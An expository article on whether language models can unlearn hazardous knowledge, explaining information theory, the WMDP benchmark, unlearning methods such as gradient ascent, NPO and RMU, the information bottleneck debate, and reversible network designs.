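# Can neural networks that discard no information unlearn hazardous knowledge?

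## What unlearning asks for, and two places where a network keeps information

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or a chosen capability, no longer affects it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and for some years the main motive was privacy law. European data protection rules let people demand the erasure of their personal data, but a company that deletes someone's records still has any model it trained on them. Lizzo and Heck (2026) recount in *Unlearning in LLMs* that the early aim was a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the deleted data. More recently, researchers have applied unlearning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

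Some neural networks discard no information about their inputs. Engineers have built a few that can run backwards, from output to input, and a 2025 proof shows that ordinary language models almost surely map different prompts to different internal states. This does not mean that such networks cannot forget anything, because a network keeps information about two different things in two different places.

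### Weights and hidden states

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A layer multiplies and adds the entries of these lists in a fixed pattern, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes new lists to the next layer. After dozens of layers, an output step turns the last list into a probability for every token that might come next.

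The multipliers in this calculation are the weights, which the model learns in training. The model predicts the next token of some text, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more probable. This repeats over an enormous quantity of text. After training, the weights stay the same whatever anyone types. The lists that the layers compute are called hidden states, or activations, and each new prompt produces new ones.

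The hidden states hold information about the current input, and the weights hold whatever remains of the training data. A model uses both when it recalls a fact. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that information about the subject of a statement is strongest in the earlier layers, information about its object is strongest in the early-to-middle layers, and the last token of the prompt becomes especially important from the middle layers on. A late hidden state can therefore hold an answer that came from the weights and appeared nowhere in the prompt.

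### What it means to lose nothing

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Doubling a whole number is injective, but squaring is not, since 3 and −3 both give 9. Every injective map has an inverse in principle, because each output comes from only one input, but finding that input may take too long to be practical. An invertible network, also called reversible, has an inverse that can be computed in practice, because its designers choose layers whose inputs can be computed exactly from their outputs.

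Mutual information puts a number on how much one quantity reveals about another. Write $H(X)$ for the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, so that a fair choice among eight possibilities has three bits, and $H(X\mid Y)$ for the average uncertainty left once $Y$ is known. Then

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

If $Y$ reveals only which half of the eight possibilities $X$ falls in, two bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is one bit. Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard it is to recover $X$ from $Y$. A scrambled copy of a file has full mutual information with the original if the scrambling is injective, even if unscrambling it would take a million years.

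The data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information about a source. Suppose $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, as when someone computes $Z$ from $Y$ without looking at $X$ again. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

To prove this, the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ can be written as either $I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y)$ or $I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z)$. The term $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero because $Z$ adds no information about $X$ once $Y$ is known, and $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. If the step from $Y$ to $Z$ is injective, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is also zero and no information about $X$ is lost.

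In a network where each layer works only on the output of the one before, information about the prompt cannot increase from one layer to the next, and in an injective network it stays constant. The same inequality applies to the weights, with the training data as the source. Training turns data into weights, and unlearning turns those weights into edited weights. Anything computed from the edited weights alone contains no more information about the data than those weights do. If unlearning really removes information from the weights, it can therefore be restored only from an outside source.

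### A table with one row missing

A toy network illustrates the separation. It accepts eight questions, numbered 1 to 8. Its layers copy the question number forward unchanged, and a final step looks up the number in a table stored in the weights and prints the answer. Each answer is a four-digit code drawn independently at random during "training". A question drawn at random carries 3 bits of information, while each code carries about 13.3 bits, the base-two logarithm of 10,000.

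We could erase row 5, or we could leave it in place and add a rule that makes the network print a blank whenever question 5 comes up.

| Network | Bits about the question in each layer | Bits about code 5 in the weights | Printed for question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 13.3 | the code |
| Row 5 erased | 3 | 0 | a blank |
| Row 5 kept, blanking rule added | 3 | 13.3 | a blank |

Erasing the row removes the answer even though every layer still preserves the question in full, so preserving the input does not protect the code from erasure. The third network is the worrying one because it looks identical to the second to anyone who can only type questions, but anyone who can open the weights can read the code. Much of the evidence on real unlearned models concerns whether they resemble the second network or the third.

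To interpret a mutual information figure, we need to know what was allowed to vary. Suppose we hold the eight codes fixed, with all eight different, and draw the question at random. The mutual information between the hidden state and the correct code is then 3 bits both before and after the erasure, because the hidden state determines the question and the question determines the code. This makes the erasure look like a failure, but getting the code from the question requires the old table, which already contains the answer.

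Deleting row 5 erased its answer completely because the eight codes were independent. If row 6 had held "the answer to question 5, plus one", all 13.3 bits would have survived the deletion. Knowledge in real models is less neatly separated. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous capabilities often arise from many pieces of knowledge in combination, are distributed across a model's weights, and may come back when the model recombines harmless facts that the developer chose to keep.

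### Two goals under one name

What would it mean for unlearning to have succeeded? The classical answer compares the unlearned model with a reference model, one trained in the same way but never on the forget set, the data whose effect is to go. The remaining training data is the retain set. Let $D$ be all the training data, $S$ the forget set and $A$ the training procedure. Since training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), $A$ yields a spread of possible weights and not a single outcome. The formal requirement, borrowed from privacy research, is that for every set $R$ of possible weights

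$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U\in R] + \delta,$$

where $U$ stands for the unlearned weights, and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can reliably tell from the weights whether they came from unlearning or from a fresh start.

A reference model still answers questions about data it was not trained on. TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, consists of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers add these authors to a model through brief extra training, so it is practical to train a second copy without some of them. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example. When asked what one author's parents did, the original model correctly answers that they were a florist and a game developer, while the model trained without that author answers that they were a doctor and a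 military officer. By the classical standard, an unlearned model should make up an equally plausible answer.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that this standard covers only one of the two goals that people now call unlearning. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is a sample. The reference model for unlearning in this sense is $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behaviour, including any missing from the forget set. Most of the literature calls both goals "unlearning", and the later sections do the same.

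A shape classifier illustrates the difference. Its forget set holds two circles and a star, and the rest of the data has plenty of circles but few stars. A model retrained without the three examples fails on the star but still recognises both circles, because it learned about circles from the others. This fully meets the narrower goal, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to remove the ability to recognise circles.

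Hazardous knowledge usually resembles the circles. A fact about growing a virus may appear in hundreds of papers, textbooks and forum posts, so a model trained without any one of them would know it just as well. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that if the model has memorised none of the examples in a forget set, the right way to untrain them is to leave the model as it is. They also point out that researchers working on large pretrained models seldom know which texts produced a capability, and that their forget sets may never have been in the training data. The usual privacy test is misleading here, because an attacker who tries to work out whether a given document was in the training set may fail on every document in the forget set while the model can still explain the subject.

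So a developer worried about weapons needs the second goal, removing the capability whatever data it came from, which is much harder to define. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody can list $S^{\text{full}}$, and for very general abilities there may be no natural set to list. Training the reference model for comparison is usually not feasible either. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the scale of the training data and to outside auditors' lack of access to proprietary datasets. Barez and colleagues regard privacy requests as the most viable use of unlearning, since those concern an identifiable record. They add that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. A model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may also fail to notice and avoid them.

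### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Without a reference model, researchers need another way to measure unlearning. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

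The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous ones would itself be a hazard. The writers instead covered knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of the dangerous kind, and removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

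The first half of that reading is sound for a model nobody has tampered with. It is weaker after unlearning, since a model can score 25% with its table intact and a blanking rule added. A smaller problem is that unlearning studies aim for 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model that had never read a hazardous text might score higher, since it could presumably work out some answers from ordinary biology.

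Li and colleagues also built the second goal into their rules. The unlearning method may not train on the test questions and must instead generalise from related text, such as the research papers behind the biology questions.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Three approaches recur in the cases ahead, two of them in their 2024 form. Later sections report how these starting points fared. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats all three as standard, but warns that in dual-use fields they severely damage neighbouring harmless knowledge.

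Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to the text in front of it. Gradient ascent lowers that probability on the forget set, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. A probability can shrink towards zero for ever, and its logarithm with it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that the push on an example does not weaken once the model has stopped predicting it, so the weights keep moving at full speed long after there is anything left to gain. On TOFU the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure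 they call catastrophic collapse.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, adapts a method for teaching models which of two responses people prefer. NPO keeps the rejected response and drops the preferred one. With $\pi_0$ for the original model before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

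Zhang and colleagues call $\pi_0$ the "reference model", which is confusing because it has seen the entire forget set. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, differentiating the formula shows that each example gets the same gradient as under gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 by the time the model gives a response one hundredth of its original probability, so the example then has little effect on training. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO still drifts towards collapse, but exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent in the setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse. Combined with ordinary training on the retain set, it coped with forgetting half of the TOFU authors, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

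Both of these methods act on the probability of particular texts. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues published along with WMDP, works on hidden states instead. Pick one layer. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be its hidden state at token $t$ in the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ the same state in a frozen copy of the original. RMU minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

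Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, and $u$ is a fixed, randomly chosen direction. The first term pulls the hidden states of hazardous text towards the point $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the point's distance from the origin. The second term keeps the hidden states of harmless text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. When the subject is hazardous, later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal that they can make little use of. Training changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

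RMU lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model lost only one point on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, though its scores on the virology and computer security sections dropped sharply. Three older methods left the biosecurity score at 43.8% or higher and lowered the MMLU score by about seven points or more. RMU does not work equally well on every model. When Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general knowledge into one score between 0 and 1, RMU raised it from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B but by at most 0.01 on three other models of similar size.

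A decomposition by Shkabrii and colleagues helps explain the collateral damage. The average squared distance from the hidden states to a fixed target equals the squared distance from their mean to the target, plus their variance around that mean. Minimising the first term of RMU's loss therefore moves the hidden states and also pulls them closer together, which erases distinctions unrelated to the hazard. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this on 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major, by using RMU to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU removed those occupations, but accuracy on the majors also fell from 99% to 19%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

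RMU is the method that comes closest to making a layer discard its input. If the first term reached zero, every hazardous text would produce the same state at that layer, and the layer would no longer be injective. In practice, training moves the states close together but leaves them distinct, and the small differences between them may be enough to preserve the full prompt, even if later layers can't use them. Most of the weights never change. Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small decoders, to read the answers out of the hidden states. The probes did little better than chance, which they took as evidence that the knowledge was more than superficially hidden. They also acknowledged that a method that changes three layers may obfuscate knowledge more than it removes it. In the toy network, that would mean garbling question 5 before it reaches a table that still has all eight rows.

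## Networks that can be run backwards, and the theory that learning needs compression

Since 2015, engineers have built networks that discard no information, and these learn about as well as ordinary ones. This conflicts with a theory proposed that year, which says that ordinary training leads a network to discard most of what its input contains and keep only what helps to predict the answer. If the theory were right, networks that discard nothing would learn poorly, and there would be little reason to ask what they can unlearn. RMU discards information in a similar way when it pushes the hidden states of hazardous texts towards a single point, so that later layers can hardly tell the texts apart.

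### The information bottleneck

The theory grew out of the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. Let $X$ be an input, such as a photograph, and $Y$ the target, such as the name of the animal in it. A representation $T$ is anything computed from $X$, possibly with some randomness. The method chooses the $T$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

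The first term is the number of bits that $T$ keeps about the input, and the second is the number it keeps about the target. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of a bit about the target relative to a bit about the input.

Suppose $X$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, drawn at random, and $Y$ is whether it exceeds 4. Copying the number stores 3 bits about $X$ and provides 1 bit about $Y$. Recording only which half it lies in stores 1 bit and still provides 1 bit about $Y$. Recording nothing stores and provides 0 bits. With $\beta = 2$, the three scores are 1, −1 and 0, so the method chooses the lowest score and records only the half. With $\beta$ below 1, it records nothing.

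Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this to neural networks, treating each layer as a representation of the input. Their argument starts from the shortage of data. A representation may look more informative about the target on the training examples than it really is, and they cite a theorem that caps the discrepancy at a quantity of order

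$$\frac{K\,|Y|}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $|Y|$ the number of possible labels and $K$ the number of different states that $T$ can take. They then put $2^{I(X;T)}$ in place of $K$, so each extra bit about the input doubles the cap. "Compression is thus necessary for generalization," they conclude, where generalisation means doing well on examples outside the training set.

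That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The theorem concerns the worst case, as Tishby and Zaslavsky acknowledge in their next sentence, and a network can do far better than its worst case. With 3,482 training examples, two labels, and a layer that keeps all 12 bits of its input, the cap is about 139 bits, leaving out the theorem's constant, although a two-way label holds at most one bit. A cap that high guarantees nothing, but it doesn't show that the network will fail. Experiments were therefore needed to determine whether networks must compress.

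Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported observing this in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, each with a yes-or-no label. The network's layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and checked which input patterns landed in the same bins.

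Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 such networks from different random starting weights, and all followed much the same path. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input for thousands more. They called the second stage the compression phase and believed it was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, which is learning the quirks of the training examples instead of the general rule.

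They also proposed that the compression comes from the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches push the weights in similar directions. After about 350 passes through the data, the differences between batches became larger than their average push, and from then on the weights wandered like particles diffusing in a liquid. They argued that this random motion wipes out detail the network doesn't need. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed a good deal of information about the label.

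### A dispute about bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) doubted that any of this held in general. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, they first reran the original code and got the original result. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most practical networks used ReLU at the time. The compression phase disappeared, and estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

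A single tanh unit shows why the choice matters. Suppose the unit multiplies its input by a weight and then applies tanh, and the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs are about −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. These fall into four different bins, so the binned output carries 2 bits about the input. With a weight of 5, the inputs 1 and 2 give roughly 0.99991 and 0.999999996, which share the top bin. The two negative inputs share the bottom bin, so the binned output carries only 1 bit. Training tends to enlarge the weights of a tanh network, so the estimate falls. But the unit still produces four different numbers, and the next layer receives those numbers, not the bins. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive outputs further apart.

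*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that, without the bins, $I(X;T)$ can't fall during training if the network involves no randomness and its activation function always increases, as tanh does. If the inputs vary continuously, $I(X;T)$ is infinite. If there are finitely many inputs, it equals $H(X)$, the full uncertainty about the input, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, which a continuous random draw has no chance of landing in. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the 2017 measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened out at 12 bits, the whole of the input. The theoretical result doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU sends every negative number to zero and can permanently merge inputs.

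To find out what was still changing in those tanh networks, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite and allows it to change. The mutual information fell when the network moved examples with the same label close together, because the noise then made them harder to tell apart. Networks without noise formed the same clusters, and the binned estimate roughly measured how tight those clusters were. In a larger network that classifies handwritten digits, nearly all of the 10,000 test images still had a unique pattern even with only two bins per unit. RMU's pull on hidden states produces the same kind of clustering.

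Experiments also cast doubt on the claim that compression helps networks generalise. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a noisy tanh network that showed compression and classified 97% of test cases correctly. When they constrained its weights so that its units no longer reached the flat ends of tanh, compression almost disappeared and accuracy rose to 98%. Saxe and colleagues found networks that both compressed and generalised, networks that did neither, networks that only compressed, and networks that only generalised. They also trained tanh networks on the entire dataset at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression, and the networks compressed just as much as before.

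One of their experiments still supports part of the theory. They gave a network 30 useful inputs and 70 of pure noise, and measured the information in its hidden layer, assuming a fixed amount of blurring. Information about the useless inputs eventually fell, while total information about the input rose. The network learned to ignore the useless inputs while it was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

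### What the defenders answered

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on a public reviewing site while the paper was still under review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still saw no compression. Another group later applied a new estimator to the ReLU example and did see compression.

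The 2017 paper also contains a more principled defence. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, and so can't distinguish a simple rule from a scrambled one. They therefore treated the network as slightly noisy, so that differences too small to survive the noise don't count. Saxe and colleagues objected that the networks contain no such noise in training or in use, and that the amount assumed is arbitrary. Two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, depending on how they scale their hidden states. Both objections seem right. A noisy measure describes how robustly a layer separates its inputs, but it doesn't show that the layer has lost information.

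In his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2022) restated the two-phase account. He also analysed infinitely wide networks, where he could compute many of the quantities exactly or bound them, and reported that compressing the input helped those networks generalise. However, Lorenzen and colleagues list the paper behind that analysis among those that observed no compression phase.

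Lorenzen and colleagues measured mutual information without bins by training networks that round each unit's output to one of a small number of values before passing it on. Because the rounding is part of the network, they could compute the mutual information exactly by counting. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. In larger networks, compression disappeared even at low precision, because many units with a few values each have enough combinations to give every input its own.

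Other work is just as divided. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted their bins to the range of each network's activity and found compression even with activation functions that never flatten out. The amount varied widely with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. Of the 21 studies Lorenzen and colleagues classify, six found compression, six did not and nine had mixed results. Even *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review by Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, calls the findings inconsistent.

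Most of this dispute is about how to measure a loss of information that may not occur. A network built so that it cannot lose information avoids this difficulty.

### A block that always has an inverse

Many modern networks use residual layers, which compute $y = x + F(x)$, adding something to their input instead of replacing it. Such a layer need not be injective. For example, if training produced $F(x) = -x$, the layer would map every input to zero. Even when a residual layer is injective, there is usually no formula for recovering $x$ from $y$, because $x$ appears both by itself and inside $F$.

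The reversible block avoids this by splitting the input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changing one at a time:

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1).$$

To undo it, start with the half that changed last. The output contains $y_1$, so we can compute $G(y_1)$ and subtract it from $y_2$, which gives $x_2$. With $x_2$ in hand we can compute $F(x_2)$ and subtract that from $y_1$:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2).$$

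With $F(u) = 3u$, $G(u) = u^2$ and the input $(1, 2)$, the forward computation gives $y_1 = 1 + 3\cdot 2 = 7$ and $y_2 = 2 + 7^2 = 51$, so the output is $(7, 51)$. The inverse computation gives $x_2 = 51 - 7^2 = 2$ and then $x_1 = 7 - 3\cdot 2 = 1$.

The function $G$ in this example is not injective, since 7 and −7 have the same square, but the block can still be inverted because neither direction requires inverting $F$ or $G$. Both directions compute $F$ and $G$ forwards, from a number available on both sides of the block, and the inverse subtracts exactly what the block added. The inverse therefore exists for any $F$ and $G$ that always give the same output for the same input. Cryptographers have long used the same method in the Feistel cipher, which can be decrypted even though its scrambling function has no inverse.

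This matters for unlearning because $F$ and $G$ hold all the weights, and we can overwrite whatever $F$ has learned while keeping the block invertible. If we replace $3u$ with zero in the example, the input $(1, 2)$ gives $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2 + 1 = 3$. Running backwards gives $x_2 = 3 - 1 = 2$ and $x_1 = 1$. The new block preserves its input as perfectly as the old one did, but it no longer contains the 3 that $F$ used to multiply by.

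The table of random codes from the earlier toy network fits into such a block. Let $x_2$ be the question number, set $x_1$ to zero, and let $F$ look up the code. Then $y_1$ is the answer. If we erase row 5, the block returns zero for question 5, and the inverse still recovers the question number. Erasing the row removes the code from the block, as it did from the ordinary network.

Saved hidden states, however, can reveal what the old $F$ computed. Anyone who kept the old output $(7, 51)$ along with its input can subtract 1 from 7 and learn that the old $F$ turned 2 into 6. The same applies to networks that aren't reversible, since a record of any machine's past answers reveals those answers.

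### i-RevNet

In 2017 Aidan Gomez and colleagues used blocks of this kind in RevNet, an image classifier designed to save memory during training. RevNet as a whole couldn't run backwards, because it shrank the image between some of its blocks by discarding pixels. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) removed those steps to test whether a good classifier has to lose information.

The main obstacle was that image networks reduce the height and width of the image as they go, partly to save computation, often by keeping only the largest value in each small square. i-RevNet instead stacks the four values in each two-by-two square as four channels at one position. This halves the height and width but keeps every value, so the step is easy to reverse. The rest of the network is a chain of blocks that each add a function of one half of the values to the other half, then swap the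 two halves.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's highest-ranked class is wrong.

| Network | Weights | Top-1 error | Invertible up to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% | no |
| RevNet | 28 million | 25.2% | no |
| i-RevNet, wide version | 181 million | 24.7% | yes |
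| i-RevNet, compact version | 29 million | 26.7% | yes |

The wide version matches the accuracy of ResNet, the standard network of the time, but needs about seven times as many weights. The compact version has roughly as many weights as the ordinary networks, but its error rate is two percentage points higher than ResNet's. Training took about a third longer than for a plain RevNet. Invertibility may therefore have modest drawbacks, although Jacobsen and colleagues did little tuning and expected more tuning to narrow the gap.

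They then ran the compact network backwards from its last convolutional layer, the final stage before the classifier. The reconstructed photographs differed from the originals by about three parts in a million, close to the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. By that layer, the network has done nearly all the processing it needs to tell a thousand kinds of object apart, yet its hidden state still contains the whole picture.

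The hidden state holds the image in a fragile form, though. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the last layer responds to small changes in an image. An image consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can change in 150,528 independent directions. For a typical image, the 1,000 directions with the strongest response account for 80% of the total, and the top 10,000 account for 97%. Changes in most of the remaining directions barely move the hidden state. The exact inverse can still recover the image because it uses the right formula and precise numbers. Someone with only a slightly imprecise copy of the hidden state would probably lose much of the detail.

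i-RevNet also clusters its inputs. At each depth, Jacobsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states for 100 of the classes. Accuracy rose with depth in much the same way for i-RevNet and ResNet, as images of the same class moved together and became easier to separate with flat boundaries. About 200 directions in the last layer were enough for nearly full accuracy. This is the geometric effect that Goldfeld and colleagues found behind the apparent compression, in a network that compresses nothing.

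The network does lose information at the end. Its classifier averages the last layer over all positions in the image, sets negative values to zero and computes 1,000 scores, one for each class. This turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000, so some images must get the same scores.

i-RevNet refutes the claim that hidden layers have to discard information for a network to generalise. A single working example is enough for that, and this one is far larger than the 12-digit toy on which the compression phase first appeared. Several weaker claims survive. A network's final answer has to leave out most of its input, since a choice among 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits. Drawing similar inputs together may well be necessary. And an engineer can still force a network through a bottleneck on purpose, as some unlearning methods do.

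For some tasks, keeping all the information is an advantage. *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2020) introduces an invertible network for repairing damaged images. On heavily noisy photographs of faces, it scored 28.1 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity, compared with 26.5 for a conventional network with nearly six times as many weights. The networks also differ in other ways, so invertibility may not explain the whole improvement.

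They suggest that a network that can't discard anything can still remove noise from an image by mapping the noise to values so close to zero that nobody sees them. The image then looks clean, but it still contains the information needed to put the noise back.

### Reversible language models

Engineers today build reversible language models to save memory, as Gomez and colleagues did. To adjust the weights, training works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, and at each layer it needs the hidden state that the layer received. An ordinary model stores all of these states, so its memory use grows with every layer. A reversible model stores only the last hidden states and recomputes the earlier ones as training moves back through the layers.

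Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, published several such designs in December 2025. One of them is the reversible block itself. In that design $F$ is attention, the part of a layer that lets each token draw on other tokens, and $G$ is the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Their simplest design doesn't split the hidden state at all. It computes each state from the two before it:

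$$p_{\ell+1} = p_{\ell-1} + 2h\,f_\ell(p_\ell).$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $h$ is a fixed number that sets the step size, and $f_\ell$ contains both the attention and the feed-forward part. Given $p_{\ell+1}$ and $p_\ell$, we can compute $f_\ell(p_\ell)$ and subtract to get $p_{\ell-1}$. This works as before, with two neighbouring layers in place of the two halves, and $f_\ell$ can again be any function.

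The reversible model used much less memory, so a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes could process 257 examples at a time, compared with 26 for an ordinary model. Recomputing the hidden states adds 30 to 50% to the work, but the larger batches more than made up for it. The reversible model processed 21% more examples per second than the ordinary one when both had 16 layers, and about twice as many when both had 96.

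Making the models reversible reduced their quality little, if at all. Gal and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019 that is small by current standards, and measured how badly each one predicted text it hadn't seen, so lower scores are better. At about 770 million weights, the ordinary model scored 2.70 and two reversible designs scored 2.62 and 2.61. At 124 million weights, the ordinary model was slightly better, scoring 2.90 against 2.91 and 2.94 for the reversible designs. They also report scores on five question-answering tests, but several of those are close to chance, so the prediction scores are better evidence.

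Few developers will retrain a large model from scratch to save memory, so Gal and colleagues also worked out how to convert an existing one. An ordinary layer computes $p_{j+1} = p_j + f_j(p_j)$. Since $p_j$ itself equals $p_{j-1} + f_{j-1}(p_{j-1})$, we can rewrite the layer, for any number $a$, as

$$p_{j+1} = a\,p_{j-1} + (1-a)\,p_j + f_j(p_j) + a\,f_{j-1}(p_{j-1}).$$

Nothing has changed yet, and we still can't solve for $p_{j-1}$, because it is also the input to $f_{j-1}$. The conversion replaces that input with an estimate, $p_j - f_{j-1}(p_j)$, which doesn't involve $p_{j-1}$. The only $p_{j-1}$ left is the one multiplied by $a$, so as long as $a$ isn't zero, we can find it by subtracting the other terms and dividing by $a$.

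The estimate is accurate only when each layer changes its input slightly, which Gal and colleagues say is common. The converted model therefore only approximates the original, and running it backwards does not invert the original. To bring the two models closer, Gal and colleagues trained the converted model to reproduce the original's output probabilities. For TinyLlama, a model with about a billion weights, this took 80,000 examples, and its scores on the five tests then changed by between −2.6 and +1.3 percentage points.

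Another conversion from the same month has a weaker guarantee. In *RevFFN*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the hidden states of an existing model, Qwen1.5-MoE, into two halves and wrapped its layers in a reversible scaffold. But their attention step uses both halves to update the first one, $y_1 = x_1 + F(x_1, x_2)$. Reversing it means solving $x_1 = y_1 - F(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ appears on both sides, as it does for an ordinary residual layer. They guess a value for $x_1$ and refine the guess once, and they report that the error is negligible. That may be true for the weights they trained, but the equations don't guarantee it for every $F$. Peak memory was 39.5 gigabytes, compared with 65.4 for standard fine-tuning. This is a saving of about 40%, although they give it as 49% in the text.

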